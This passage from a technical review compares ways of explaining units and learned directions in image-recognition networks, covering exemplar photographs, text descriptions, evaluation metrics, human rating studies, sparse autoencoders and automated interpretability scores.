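| Plain wall | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Product** | | | **0.69** | | **0.23** |

"Zebra" loses because it doesn't fit the shirt, which activates the unit almost as strongly as the zebra does. The wall has no influence.

The method takes only four minutes to label every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50, but its labels depend heavily on the word list. For output units, whose correct names are known, the labels' average similarity to the true name was 0.97 when the list contained the ImageNet class names and 0.53 with the 20,000 common words.

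### Fitting the whole range of activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that methods like this look at far too few photographs. They switched off each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on every photograph in the validation set. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activate the channel most:

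| Photographs included | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top half | 77% |

Each top photograph matters more than an average one, but there are so few that together they account for very little. The same is true of nine exemplars. The figures may exaggerate the problem, because switching a channel off also removes any constant, low-level response, which no description of image content could explain. Still, they fit the finding that people shown extreme exemplars do much worse on less extreme photographs.

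Oikarinen and Weng's remedy is to describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image. It comes either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP that scores each concept separately. The method fits the weights to the activations on all the training photographs, then searches for a list of at most ten concepts that predicts them nearly as well. For one ResNet-50 unit, the explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. If an image has a 90% chance of containing skis and a 20% chance of containing a sled, those two terms add about 2.7 to the predicted activation. At lower activations, the same unit responds to dog-like animals, which someone looking only at the top photographs would miss.

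### Searching for a better word

*LINE* generates new concepts instead of choosing from a fixed list. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five whose photographs scored highest and five chosen at random. A small language model uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept to summarize the best three, and *LINE* selects the concept with the highest score.

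For one unit, the scoreboard began with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search found "weightlifting". The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower. On average, the winning concept came from the language model for 25% of units and from the starting labels for the rest.

The method can try things that no photograph in a dataset contains, so it could in principle discover a hidden trigger. But the language model has to propose that trigger, guided only by the scores of labels it has already tried. For a feature that responds to graduation clothing, the starting labels were unrelated and the search never found the subject. The method can also keep refining its description of one meaning of a polysemantic unit and leave out the others.

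### Descriptions that summarize the baseline

Several methods start from the exemplars. MILAN, an early one, trains a model on captions that people wrote for highly activating images, then has it caption a unit's top 15 images. Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) captions crops of the top images and has a language model summarize the captions. CLIP-Dissect's weights come from the top 100 photographs, so it also summarizes exemplars, though more than a person would normally see. The multimodal agent that runs its own experiments uses exemplars too, but can also edit images and generate new ones.

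A caption made only from nine exemplars can't add any information about the unit beyond what they show. It may still help a viewer who would have missed the pattern, but it will mislead them if the captioner picked the wrong one. If all nine photographs show a dog with a tennis ball, a captioner has no better grounds than a person for deciding whether the dog or the ball matters. Linear Explanations and LINE use other evidence, so they could give people new information.

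### Drawing the description to test it

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a unit's description by using an image generator to make pictures from it, typically 50. The network under study then processes these pictures along with a control set of ordinary photographs. If the description is good, the generated pictures should activate the unit more strongly than the controls.

CoSy measures this in two ways. Let $A_0$ be the activations for the $n$ control photographs, with mean $\bar a$, and $A_1$ those for the $m$ generated pictures, with mean $\bar b$. The first measure, AUC, is the share of all pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more:

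$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{a\in A_0}\sum_{b\in A_1}\mathbf{1}[a<b]$$

The second, MAD, is the difference between the two means in units of the controls' standard deviation:

$$\text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{a\in A_0}(a-\bar a)^2}}$$

Suppose three control photographs give activations of 0, 2 and 4, and two generated pictures give 3 and 9. The 3 is higher than two of the controls and the 9 is higher than all three, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The means are 2 and 6 and the controls' standard deviation is 2, so MAD is (6 − 2)/2 = 2. If the 9 were a 19, MAD would rise to 4.5, but AUC would stay the same because it depends only on which activation in each pair is larger.

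Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on output units of four networks. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, about what guessing would give. They also compared three methods on units near the end of six networks. CLIP-Dissect averaged between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks the label whose photographs the unit best separates from the rest, averaged between 0.73 and 0.96, and MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65.

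MILAN's scores are low partly because it tends to produce descriptions, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", that are hard for the image generator to draw. Scores were also generally lower in earlier layers, where units respond to simpler patterns. A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong, that the generator can't draw it, or that the unit is hard to describe in words.

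LINE had the best overall AUC on this benchmark, 0.95 against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. However, it searches for concepts whose generated pictures activate the unit, which is nearly what the benchmark measures, and by default it uses the same image generator as the benchmark. With a different generator, its score fell but stayed above its competitors' scores. Because of this overlap, *LINE* adds a second test without generated pictures, which correlates each unit's activations with SigLIP's scores for how well the description fits each photograph. LINE again came first overall, but by a much smaller margin (0.047 against 0.041 for DnD), and DnD beat it on both networks trained to recognize scenes. The main comparison doesn't include Linear Explanations.

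### Scores that miss a wrong description

It is easy to distinguish a unit's true name from a random one, but harder to distinguish "cat" from "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. CoSy's scores don't distinguish these two names, because pictures of black cats will activate the unit just as strongly as pictures of other cats.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) studied this problem systematically in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They point out that nearly every published score compares the unit's activation for each image with a record of whether the described concept is present in that image. The methods differ in who or what supplies that record, which images they use, and how they make the comparison.

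Their example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

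| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell it from "cat". Only IoU singles out the right answer.

The researchers turned this into two sanity checks. The *missing labels* test takes a correct description and deletes half of the marks showing where its concept is present, which imitates a description that is too specific. The *extra labels* test marks the concept as present in random additional images until the number of marks has doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score dropped for more than 90% of units in each test, both on real units and on idealized ones.

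| Outcome | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1-score, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Fail to notice missing labels | Precision, MAD, AUC as CoSy uses it |
| Fail to notice extra labels | Recall, ordinary AUC, correlation measured on a mix of top-ranked and random images |
| Fail both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |

(The table omits a few variants. The researchers' MAD doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but it compares the same means.) Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If only one image in a thousand contains the concept, doubling the number of positive labels hardly changes a score that mostly reflects the other 998 images.

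In a separate check on units with known meanings, correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones. These tests check only necessary conditions, so a metric that passes them could still have other faults.

Switching to correlation alone wouldn't fix CoSy's problem. CoSy treats every control photograph as lacking the concept, but some of the controls for "cat" will contain cats, and a metric sensitive to missing labels, such as correlation, would penalize the description for those images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a second model judge whether each image contains the concept. Another option is to measure precision with generated pictures and recall with human raters, then combine the two.

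The same framework reveals a weakness in the evidence for exemplars. Oikarinen and colleagues class the forced-choice task that Zimmermann and colleagues used on nine networks as closely related to ordinary AUC, which does not detect extra labels. If a unit responds only to dogs, someone who sees nine dogs and concludes that it responds to animals will still pick a dog over a plain wall. High scores on that task are therefore weak evidence about whether people's idea of the unit was too broad.

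### Asking people which photographs fit

Crowdsourced studies of descriptions have usually shown raters a unit's top photographs and asked whether the description fits them. This method measures only recall, and it treats the exemplars as ground truth, as the VITAL study did for hidden units, so no description could beat them.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead estimated the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the described concept across all ImageNet validation photographs. Each rater saw a description and 15 photographs, and selected the photographs that contained the concept.

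Having three people label all 50,000 photographs for one description would cost about $600, so the researchers needed to use a sample. But if a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 photographs, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none of them. They therefore chose photograph $x_i$ with a probability proportional to

$$\bigl|\bar a_i\, \bar c_i + \epsilon\bigr|$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the unit's activation and $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every photograph in play. This favors photographs that affect the correlation most. To undo the distortion, a photograph that was 20 times as likely to enter the sample as under random selection counts one twentieth as much. In trials, this needed about 30 times fewer photographs than random sampling for a similar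 error.

Raters also make mistakes, at a rate of about 13% in a pilot. With a concept present in 50 of 50,000 photographs, a single rater who labeled them all would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is really there. If $y$ of $m$ raters mark a photograph, $\eta$ is the error rate and $\pi$ is the probability before seeing any ratings, then

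$$P = \frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{m-y}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{m-y} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}\,(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

If two raters both mark the photograph, the probability rises to only 31% when $\pi = 1\%$, but to 98% when $\pi = 50\%$. If they disagree, their ratings cancel and the probability stays at $\pi$.

The researchers calculated every result twice, once with $\pi$ fixed at 1% and once with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph. Using SigLIP's estimates cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two techniques lowered the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. The $720 paid for ratings of 1,000 descriptions (five methods, two networks, 100 random units each), with 90 photographs per description and two raters per photograph.

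| Method | ResNet-50, π fixed | ViT-B/16, π fixed | Average of all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| Multimodal agent | 0.122 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.077 | 0.122 |
| DnD | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.120 |

(The last column also includes the results that use SigLIP's estimates.)

Linear Explanations came first on both networks, even though the researchers limited it to one concept per unit. They think it won because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of activations. They were somewhat surprised that the two methods built on large language models didn't do better, and suggest that these methods describe the top images too specifically and vary more in quality from unit to unit.

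The ranking needs some caution, partly because the team includes people who developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and DnD. SigLIP was also used to help write the winning descriptions, choose the photographs and, in half the results, settle disagreements between raters. The results with $\pi$ fixed don't use SigLIP to settle disagreements, and Linear Explanations still leads in them, but less clearly. Its lead over DnD on ResNet-50 is 0.021, and the standard errors of the two averages are 0.011 and 0.013. Most methods also generated their descriptions from the validation photographs that the study used to test them, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* advises against.

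All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.2 means that the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Rater errors lower the figure, but even allowing for them, a one-word label leaves most of a unit's behavior unexplained. Longer descriptions would raise it. In an automated version of the test on ResNet-50, Linear Explanations based on existing labels scored 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. It is unknown whether nine exemplars would do better on this measure.

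### What words add and what they lose

The clearest advantage of text is that a computer can search it. If each unit has a description, someone looking for every unit that responds to snow can find the candidates in seconds. With exemplars, they would have to look at nine photographs for each of several thousand units. Descriptions are also quicker to read.

A description also lets readers predict how a unit will respond to new images. Anyone given the description "striped things" can predict that the unit will respond to a barber's pole, even if none of its exemplars shows one, and then check. Nine photographs of zebras and shirts don't specify what the unit responds to, so two viewers can draw different conclusions without noticing that they disagree. With the weights in a linear explanation, readers can also predict that skis should activate the unit more than a sled.

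But some units respond to things that have no convenient name, such as a curve at a particular angle or a texture that is obvious in a photograph. A method with a fixed list of words has to pick the nearest one, and people will read that word in its ordinary sense. If a unit responds to the texture of feathers and the label is "bird", people will expect it to respond to a distant silhouette of a bird and not to a feather pillow. Exemplars would probably prevent this mistake by showing close-up plumage every time. In specialized fields such as medical imaging, the models that write descriptions may lack the relevant concepts, but exemplars only require a collection of images.

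It makes sense to use descriptions to find units and exemplars to check what the descriptions mean. This is convenient, but it doesn't show which of the two helps people predict a unit's response.

### The missing comparison

None of the studies described here gave one group of people a description and another group exemplars, and then asked both groups for the same predictions. Oikarinen and colleagues note that the large exemplar study of 2023 used no text. In their study, raters worked from the description alone.

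Their method can be adapted to fill the gap, because the framework in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also covers explanations that aren't text. Participants would see 15 photographs at a time and mark those that they expect to activate the unit strongly. Only the explanation would differ between groups:

| Group | What it shows |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The measured chance level |
| Nine exemplars | The bar to clear |
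| A caption made from the same nine exemplars | Whether putting the pattern into words helps |
| A description fitted to the whole range of activations | Whether text can replace exemplars |
| Nine exemplars and that description | Whether text adds to exemplars |

The score would be the correlation between people's marks and the unit's activations, which drops when their idea of the unit is too broad or too narrow. The two kinds of text need separate groups because they could help for different reasons. If the caption beats the exemplars it came from, people must have missed a pattern in those exemplars. If only the fitted description beats them, the exemplars probably left something out, and better-chosen photographs might work just as well.

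SigLIP should not be used in the scoring, because it measures how well a photograph fits a text, and the exemplars-only group has no text. Oikarinen and colleagues found that choosing photographs by activation alone works fairly well, and doing so would let every group judge the same photographs. $\pi$ can stay fixed when the ratings are combined. The test photographs should not be used to produce the descriptions or the exemplars, and they should include near misses, such as a wolf for a unit that seems to respond to dogs.

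At the 2025 study's rates, 100 units with 90 photographs each and two raters per photograph would cost $360 for all five groups. The cost might be several times higher, because studying exemplars takes longer than reading a word and sampling without SigLIP needs more photographs. A forced-choice test on the same units, at an easy and a hard level, would connect the results to the earlier experiments.

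## Explaining learned directions instead of single units

Even the best text descriptions left most of a unit's activation unexplained. This may be partly due to flaws in the descriptions, but a unit that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs has no single meaning that a word or picture could convey. If that is the problem, researchers should find something in the layer that has a single meaning before trying to explain it.

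They usually look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. Write $v_i(x)$ for the activation of unit $i$ on photograph $x$. A direction gives each unit a weight $u_i$, and its own activation is

$$a_u(x) = \sum_i u_i\, v_i(x)$$

A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Suppose a layer has only two units:

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | A − B |
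|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Front of a car | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Plain wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exemplars for unit A will mix cats and cars. The direction A − B responds strongly only to cats, so its exemplars will show cats.

A useful direction has to be learned, not chosen at random. *Network Dissection* (2017), the paper behind the NetDissect labeling method, applied random rotations to the 256 units of one AlexNet layer and found that the resulting directions became less interpretable as the rotation increased. This is consistent with the study of BERT, where random directions seemed as meaningful as real neurons, because NetDissect requires a match with a labeled concept, while the BERT annotators only had to notice something in common.

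In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues compared several ways of learning directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50. K-means did best. It sorts photographs into groups with similar activations and takes one direction from each group. By an automated measure, the top photographs for these directions looked more alike than those for single units. No people judged the directions, though, and a method that groups photographs by activation could be expected to find sets that look alike.

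### Testing people on units and directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran the main human comparison. (The first version of the study, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), also has an experiment with synthetic images, described below.) They started from the 80 ResNet-50 units that Zimmermann and colleagues had used and gave each one a matching direction:

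1. Find the 300 photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Record the activations of the whole layer on these photographs, and learn ten directions from them.
3. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 photographs.
4. Rank photographs by their activation along that direction, and take exemplars from both ends of the ranking.

The second step uses non-negative matrix factorization. Put the activations in a table $V$ with a row for each photograph and a column for each unit. The method looks for two smaller tables without negative entries, the directions $D$ and the amounts $C$ of each direction in each photograph, that minimize

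$$\|V - CD\|^2$$

In the two-unit example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) rebuild every photograph exactly. The cat is 6 times the first direction, and the car is 1 times the first plus 6 times the second. The amounts of the first direction, 6 and 1, match the last column of the table.

The choice of direction in the third step could bias the comparison with units. A direction picked at random might contain only noise, which would put directions at a disadvantage. Picking the direction that mattered most to the network's output would favor directions, because the units were not selected that way.

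Participants did the usual forced choice with nine minimal and nine maximal photographs. Each person answered 40 questions, either all about units or all about directions. In a second experiment, the researchers made it harder to answer by elimination. They searched the 400 least activating photographs for ones from the same classes as the maximal images, or from the nearest broader category with enough photographs. The 2026 version adds a comparison on VGG16, an older network.

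| Experiment | Units | Directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 points |
| ResNet-50, similar classes on both sides | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

The ResNet-50 differences are statistically significant ($p = 0.04$ and $p < 0.001$) in an analysis that allows for variation between units and between people. The advantage of directions grew with depth, and in the last block it was 8.2 points in the first experiment and 17.1 in the second. Controlling for classes may have widened the overall gap, but the change between the two experiments was not significant. The researchers also think the control only partly worked.

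*Local vs distributed representations* reports in its appendix that the researchers also tried choosing the direction that was most often the strongest across 2,900 photographs instead of 300. With that rule, people who saw directions had no significant advantage over the group that saw units ($p = 0.16$). The researchers kept the 300-photograph rule after further analysis of both versions, so its $p = 0.04$ deserves less weight than usual. However, the estimated effects were not very different (0.34 and 0.47 in log-odds), and the second experiment, which used the 300-photograph rule, found a larger effect.

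It is also unclear how much of the gain came from removing second meanings. Suppose 80% of a unit's top 150 photographs show cats and 20% show cars. Nine photographs drawn from these will include no cars about 13% of the time, and the query image will show a car in a fifth of those cases. Only about 2.5% of questions would then involve a meaning the participant hadn't seen, and guessing on them would lower the score by little more than one percentage point. People may also find a mixed set confusing even when it shows both meanings. Colin and colleagues describe their score as a measure of how visually coherent a set of images is, not of whether people understand the feature.

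Later evidence agrees but is weaker. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-experts rated features without knowing their source, and found those from sparse autoencoders more interpretable than raw neurons at every layer. However, they only rated the features and did not make predictions about them. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in their study of six vision transformers to avoid polysemantic neurons, but no group saw neurons, so the study doesn't show whether this helped.

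### Learned features can still have several meanings

Training an autoencoder to use few features at a time doesn't guarantee that each feature means one thing. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 sparse autoencoders and found that the features that contribute most were, on average, slightly harder to explain than the rest. All of these autoencoders came from language models, and another language model judged the features, so this is not evidence about how well people understand image features.

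They measured a feature's contribution by its share of the total activation on an input. If three features have activations of 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. They then averaged each feature's share over many inputs and sorted the features into quarters.

One language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that strongly activated it. A second model saw only the explanation and three new texts, and had to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Guessing would produce the exact order one time in six. The second model's average score was 61.8% for the quarter of features with the largest shares and 64.1% for the others. The features with the largest shares scored lower in about 65% of the autoencoders, and the difference was significant for five of the seven designs.

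A gap of 2.3 points is small, and a low score doesn't prove that a feature has several meanings, because the explanation may be poor or the judge may have misread it. Zhang and Wang therefore also trained 210 autoencoders on synthetic data with known concepts, where they needed no judge. The features with the largest shares were again less likely to stay within a single concept.

The other problem they found is that features in the top quarter were more likely to have near-duplicates, which contribute almost the same thing when the autoencoder rebuilds the layer. For example, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were almost never active together, but adding either one's contribution to the network changed its predictions in nearly the same way.

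Exemplars would correctly show that these two features are active in different situations, but not that they have the same function. If vision models split features in this way, a network might have one dog feature for dogs on grass and another for dogs indoors. People could score very well on both and still not realize that the network uses them interchangeably. A better picture of what activates each feature wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show what the feature does.

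### A better object is not a better explanation

In the comparison of units and directions, both groups saw photographs. The higher accuracy for directions therefore shows that natural exemplars work better when they explain directions instead of single units, not that another method beat exemplars. To show that a method improves on exemplars, a researcher has to compare the two on the same unit or direction.

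The cleanest design crosses the two choices:

| | Exemplars | New visualization |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | $A_{UE}$ | $A_{UV}$ |
| **Direction** | $A_{DE}$ | $A_{DV}$ |

The effect of the object is $A_{DE} - A_{UE}$. The effect of the visualization is $A_{UV} - A_{UE}$ for units and $A_{DV} - A_{DE}$ for directions. The difference between those last two,

$$(A_{DV} - A_{DE}) - (A_{UV} - A_{UE}),$$

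shows whether the visualization benefits more than exemplars do from having a cleaner object. It might, since an image optimized for a polysemantic unit may blend several meanings or show just one of them.

The extra experiment in *Local vs distributed representations* nearly fills in this table. It repeated the ResNet-50 experiment with similar classes on both sides, but replaced four of the nine photographs in each set with images made by MACO, the method that adjusts only an image's phases.

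| | Nine exemplars | Five exemplars and four MACO images |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit** | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| **Direction** | 85.1% | 80.0% |

Overall, people did significantly worse when MACO images were mixed with photographs. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points for units and 5.1 for directions, so there is no sign that synthetic images become helpful when the objects being explained are cleaner. Based on the reported margins, the difference between the two drops is 3.0 ± 3.2 points, which is too uncertain to say that the mixture hurt more for directions. This comparison is also the most direct evidence on whether a newer kind of synthetic image adds anything to photographs, though it doesn't show how well MACO images would work on their own.

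A researcher who compared directions explained by the mixture (80.0%) with units explained by exemplars (76.2%) in these results could wrongly credit the new images with the 3.8-point gain. The whole gain would come from the directions, and the images would have reduced it.

Comparisons within a row are also more reliable than comparisons between rows, because everyone within a row can answer the same questions. A direction ranks photographs differently from its unit, so each row needs its own query images, and one set may be easier or let participants guess more answers by elimination. To measure the effect of explaining directions instead of units, a study should therefore measure the chance level separately for each.

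Directions could still lead to a better explanation of the original unit. A researcher could take the three directions that contribute most to the unit and show three exemplars of each, labeled as separate groups. For the unit in InceptionV1, these groups might be cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. If people who saw the groups predicted the *unit's* response better than people who saw its nine top photographs, the grouped set would have beaten ordinary exemplars, although it too would consist of photographs, chosen and arranged more carefully.

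### What the directions leave out

All the units in a layer together describe its activations completely, since they are those activations. A learned dictionary usually gives only an approximation. Researchers could make a dictionary look good by keeping the directions that people find easy and dropping the rest, so they should also report how much of the layer it rebuilds. Write $v(x)$ for the layer's activations on a photograph and $\hat v(x)$ for the dictionary's reconstruction. A simple measure of the error is

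$$E = \frac{\sum_x \|v(x) - \hat v(x)\|^2}{\sum_x \|v(x)\|^2}$$

In the example with two units, keeping only the direction (1, 0) would rebuild the cat perfectly but turn the car from (7, 6) into (7, 0). The error is 36/121, or about 30%. People might understand that direction perfectly and still know nothing about the part it leaves out.

The objection somewhat weakens the human comparison. Participants saw only one of the ten directions learned for each unit, the one that was most often the strongest. Some of the other nine may be noise, as the researchers expect, but others may be additional meanings of the unit. The 83.5% therefore doesn't measure how well people would understand the dictionary as a whole. The researchers also fitted the ten directions only to the 300 photographs that most activated the unit, so a small error on those would not show that the directions describe the layer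 on other photographs.

The chosen directions still mattered to the network's output. When the researchers set a direction's activation to zero, the network's score for the class dropped more than when they did the same to a unit, except in the first block. Some of this difference is expected, because a direction can involve many units and removing it may change more of the layer.

A small reconstruction error is not enough either. Zhang and Wang point out that splitting one concept among several features can leave the error unchanged. What the reconstruction misses may also be small but important to the network. Researchers can check this by feeding the reconstruction into the rest of the network and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

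For a fair comparison, competing dictionaries should have about the same error. If one dictionary gives 90% accuracy with an error of 30%, and another gives 85% with an error of 5%, the first is easier to understand but leaves six times as much of the layer unexplained. The directions shown to people should be a random sample weighted by how much each contributes, because an unweighted sample from a dictionary of thousands would mostly test directions that contribute little.

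## Replacing human participants with automated scores

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that running the forced-choice task on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That estimate covers one network and one kind of reference image. Adding a second kind would double the cost, and a sparse autoencoder may have many more directions to test than the layer it was trained on has units. A program that answered the questions as people do would eliminate almost all of this cost.

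### Simulating a participant

People in the laboratory experiments said that they compared colors, patterns and small objects. A program can do something similar by picking the query image that looks more like the references. Klindt and colleagues built a simple version:

1. Take the nine photographs that activate the unit most, along with the two query images.
2. Measure how similar each query image is to each of the nine with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network.
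3. For each query image, keep the highest of its nine similarities.
4. Pick the query image with the higher number.

Klindt and colleagues gave the program questions about a ResNet-50 that people had already answered. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers, with an AUC of up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance), but less well in later ones. The program doesn't use the minimal images. The researchers tested it only with exemplars because people had done worse with synthetic images.

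The simulated participant often got nearly every question right, so its accuracy couldn't distinguish good units from very good ones. Most of the analysis therefore used a simpler index, the average similarity among the top five images. Directions from K-means beat single units on this index.

### A score for each unit

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* turns the idea into a Machine Interpretability Score. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced LPIPS with DreamSim, a similarity measure that its developers built from several vision networks and tuned to human judgments of which images look alike. Their program also uses the minimal images.

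Write $s(q,E)$ for the average similarity between a query image $q$ and a set $E$ of nine references. Let $E^+$ be the maximal references, $E^-$ the minimal ones, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the strongly and weakly activating query images. For each query image, the program computes how much more it resembles the maximal references than the minimal ones:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

The probability of a correct answer is then

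$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 questions. The researchers set the constant $\alpha$ to 0.16, using human answers for 5% of the units in IMI, so that machine and human scores would cover about the same range. (The paper multiplies by $\alpha$ instead of dividing. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying by 0.16 could never give a probability above about 65%, yet the published scores reach 0.99. Dividing fits those scores.)

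With made-up similarities, one question might look like this:

| Query image | Similarity to maximal references | Similarity to minimal references | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Weakly activating | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The two values of Δ differ by 0.40. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2.5, and $\sigma(2.5)$ is about 92%.

The 0.40 is the sum of 0.25 from the maximal references (0.55 − 0.30) and 0.15 from the minimal ones (0.40 − 0.25). If uninformative photographs that resembled both query images equally replaced the maximal references, the 0.15 would remain and the program would still score 72%. The program can therefore answer by elimination, as Colin and colleagues measured in people. But repeating their control with a program takes almost no compute, so researchers could report a separate chance level for every unit.

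### How closely the score matches people

The choice of similarity measure matters a great deal for single units and hardly at all for averages over a network:

| Similarity measure | Correlation with people, by unit | Correlation with people, by network |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | About 0.5 | 0.98 |
| DISTS | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| DreamSim | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Each unit has only about 30 human answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that the resulting noise would limit any program to a correlation of about 0.82. DreamSim is close to that limit. The correlations by network are less impressive than they look, because a program could do well largely by scoring lower on harder questions, as people do. These correlations cover 14 conditions, with several from each of two networks, presumably at different difficulty levels.

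The researchers also made predictions before collecting any answers. They scored all the untested units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, chose the 42 highest and 42 lowest in each, and recruited 236 people. The high group had an average machine score of 0.99 in both networks, and the low groups had 0.63 and 0.59. People did best on the high group, worst on the low group and in between on random units. The correlation between machine and human scores across units was 0.85. Choosing units from the two extremes raises a correlation, so the program may not rank ordinary units this well.

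They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors. They estimated that a human study of that size would cost more than a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. In a first test, sparse autoencoders brought little benefit in a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.91, but raised the average in a ResNet-50 layer from 0.85 to as much as 0.92.

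A high score doesn't mean a unit does anything sophisticated. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its average score was above chance before training began, peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the data, and then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that early in training, units detect simple things such as colors, which are easy to match.

### Can the score compare photographs with synthetic images?

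All of this validation concerns exemplars. Comparing them with synthetic images is harder because the query images are photographs, and a similarity measure may give a higher score to a pair of images simply because both are photographs.

Some of this bias cancels out. If a synthetic style lowers every similarity by the same amount, the differences in the formula don't change. But if it halves every similarity, the 0.40 in the example above becomes 0.20 and the probability drops from 92% to 78%, although the program still picks the same image. Counting right and wrong picks would avoid this distortion. Choosing a different $\alpha$ for synthetic images could also correct it, but researchers would need human answers for those images first. If they chose $\alpha$ to match people's average accuracy, the score would no longer be independent evidence about which kind of image helps more.

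The 2024 study's one check with synthetic images is in an appendix, where Zimmermann and colleagues kept all settings unchanged and found a correlation with human scores of 0.95 across networks (0.88 by rank). This is weak support, because LPIPS reached 0.98 across networks with exemplars even though it predicted single units poorly. The appendix doesn't report a correlation by unit or a test of whether the program reproduces the gap between the two kinds of image. The charted scores for synthetic images range from roughly 0.55 to 0.70, below the 0.80 or more that networks average with exemplars. These lower scores agree in direction with the human results, but a program biased toward photographs would produce the same pattern.

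Validation with exemplars can't replace this missing check. In the 2023 human data, Zimmermann and colleagues found no general relationship between how well a unit's exemplars helped people and how well its synthetic images did. Only a few networks showed a moderate correlation.

IMI has human answers for both kinds of image on the same units, so researchers could run a better check without recruiting anyone. For each unit, they would subtract accuracy with exemplars from accuracy with synthetic images, once for people and once for the program, and see whether the two differences agree. Even a good result would apply only to the older synthetic images in IMI. It would be weak evidence about VITAL, which optimizes its images to resemble photographs in a network's internal activations and might therefore raise scores on a similarity measure more than it helps people.

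Meanwhile, a biased program can still save money if people test a random sample of the units. Let $h_u$ be the new method's advantage over exemplars on unit $u$ according to people, and $m_u$ its advantage according to the program. The program scores all $M$ units and people judge a sample $S$ of $n$ units. The estimate of the average advantage is

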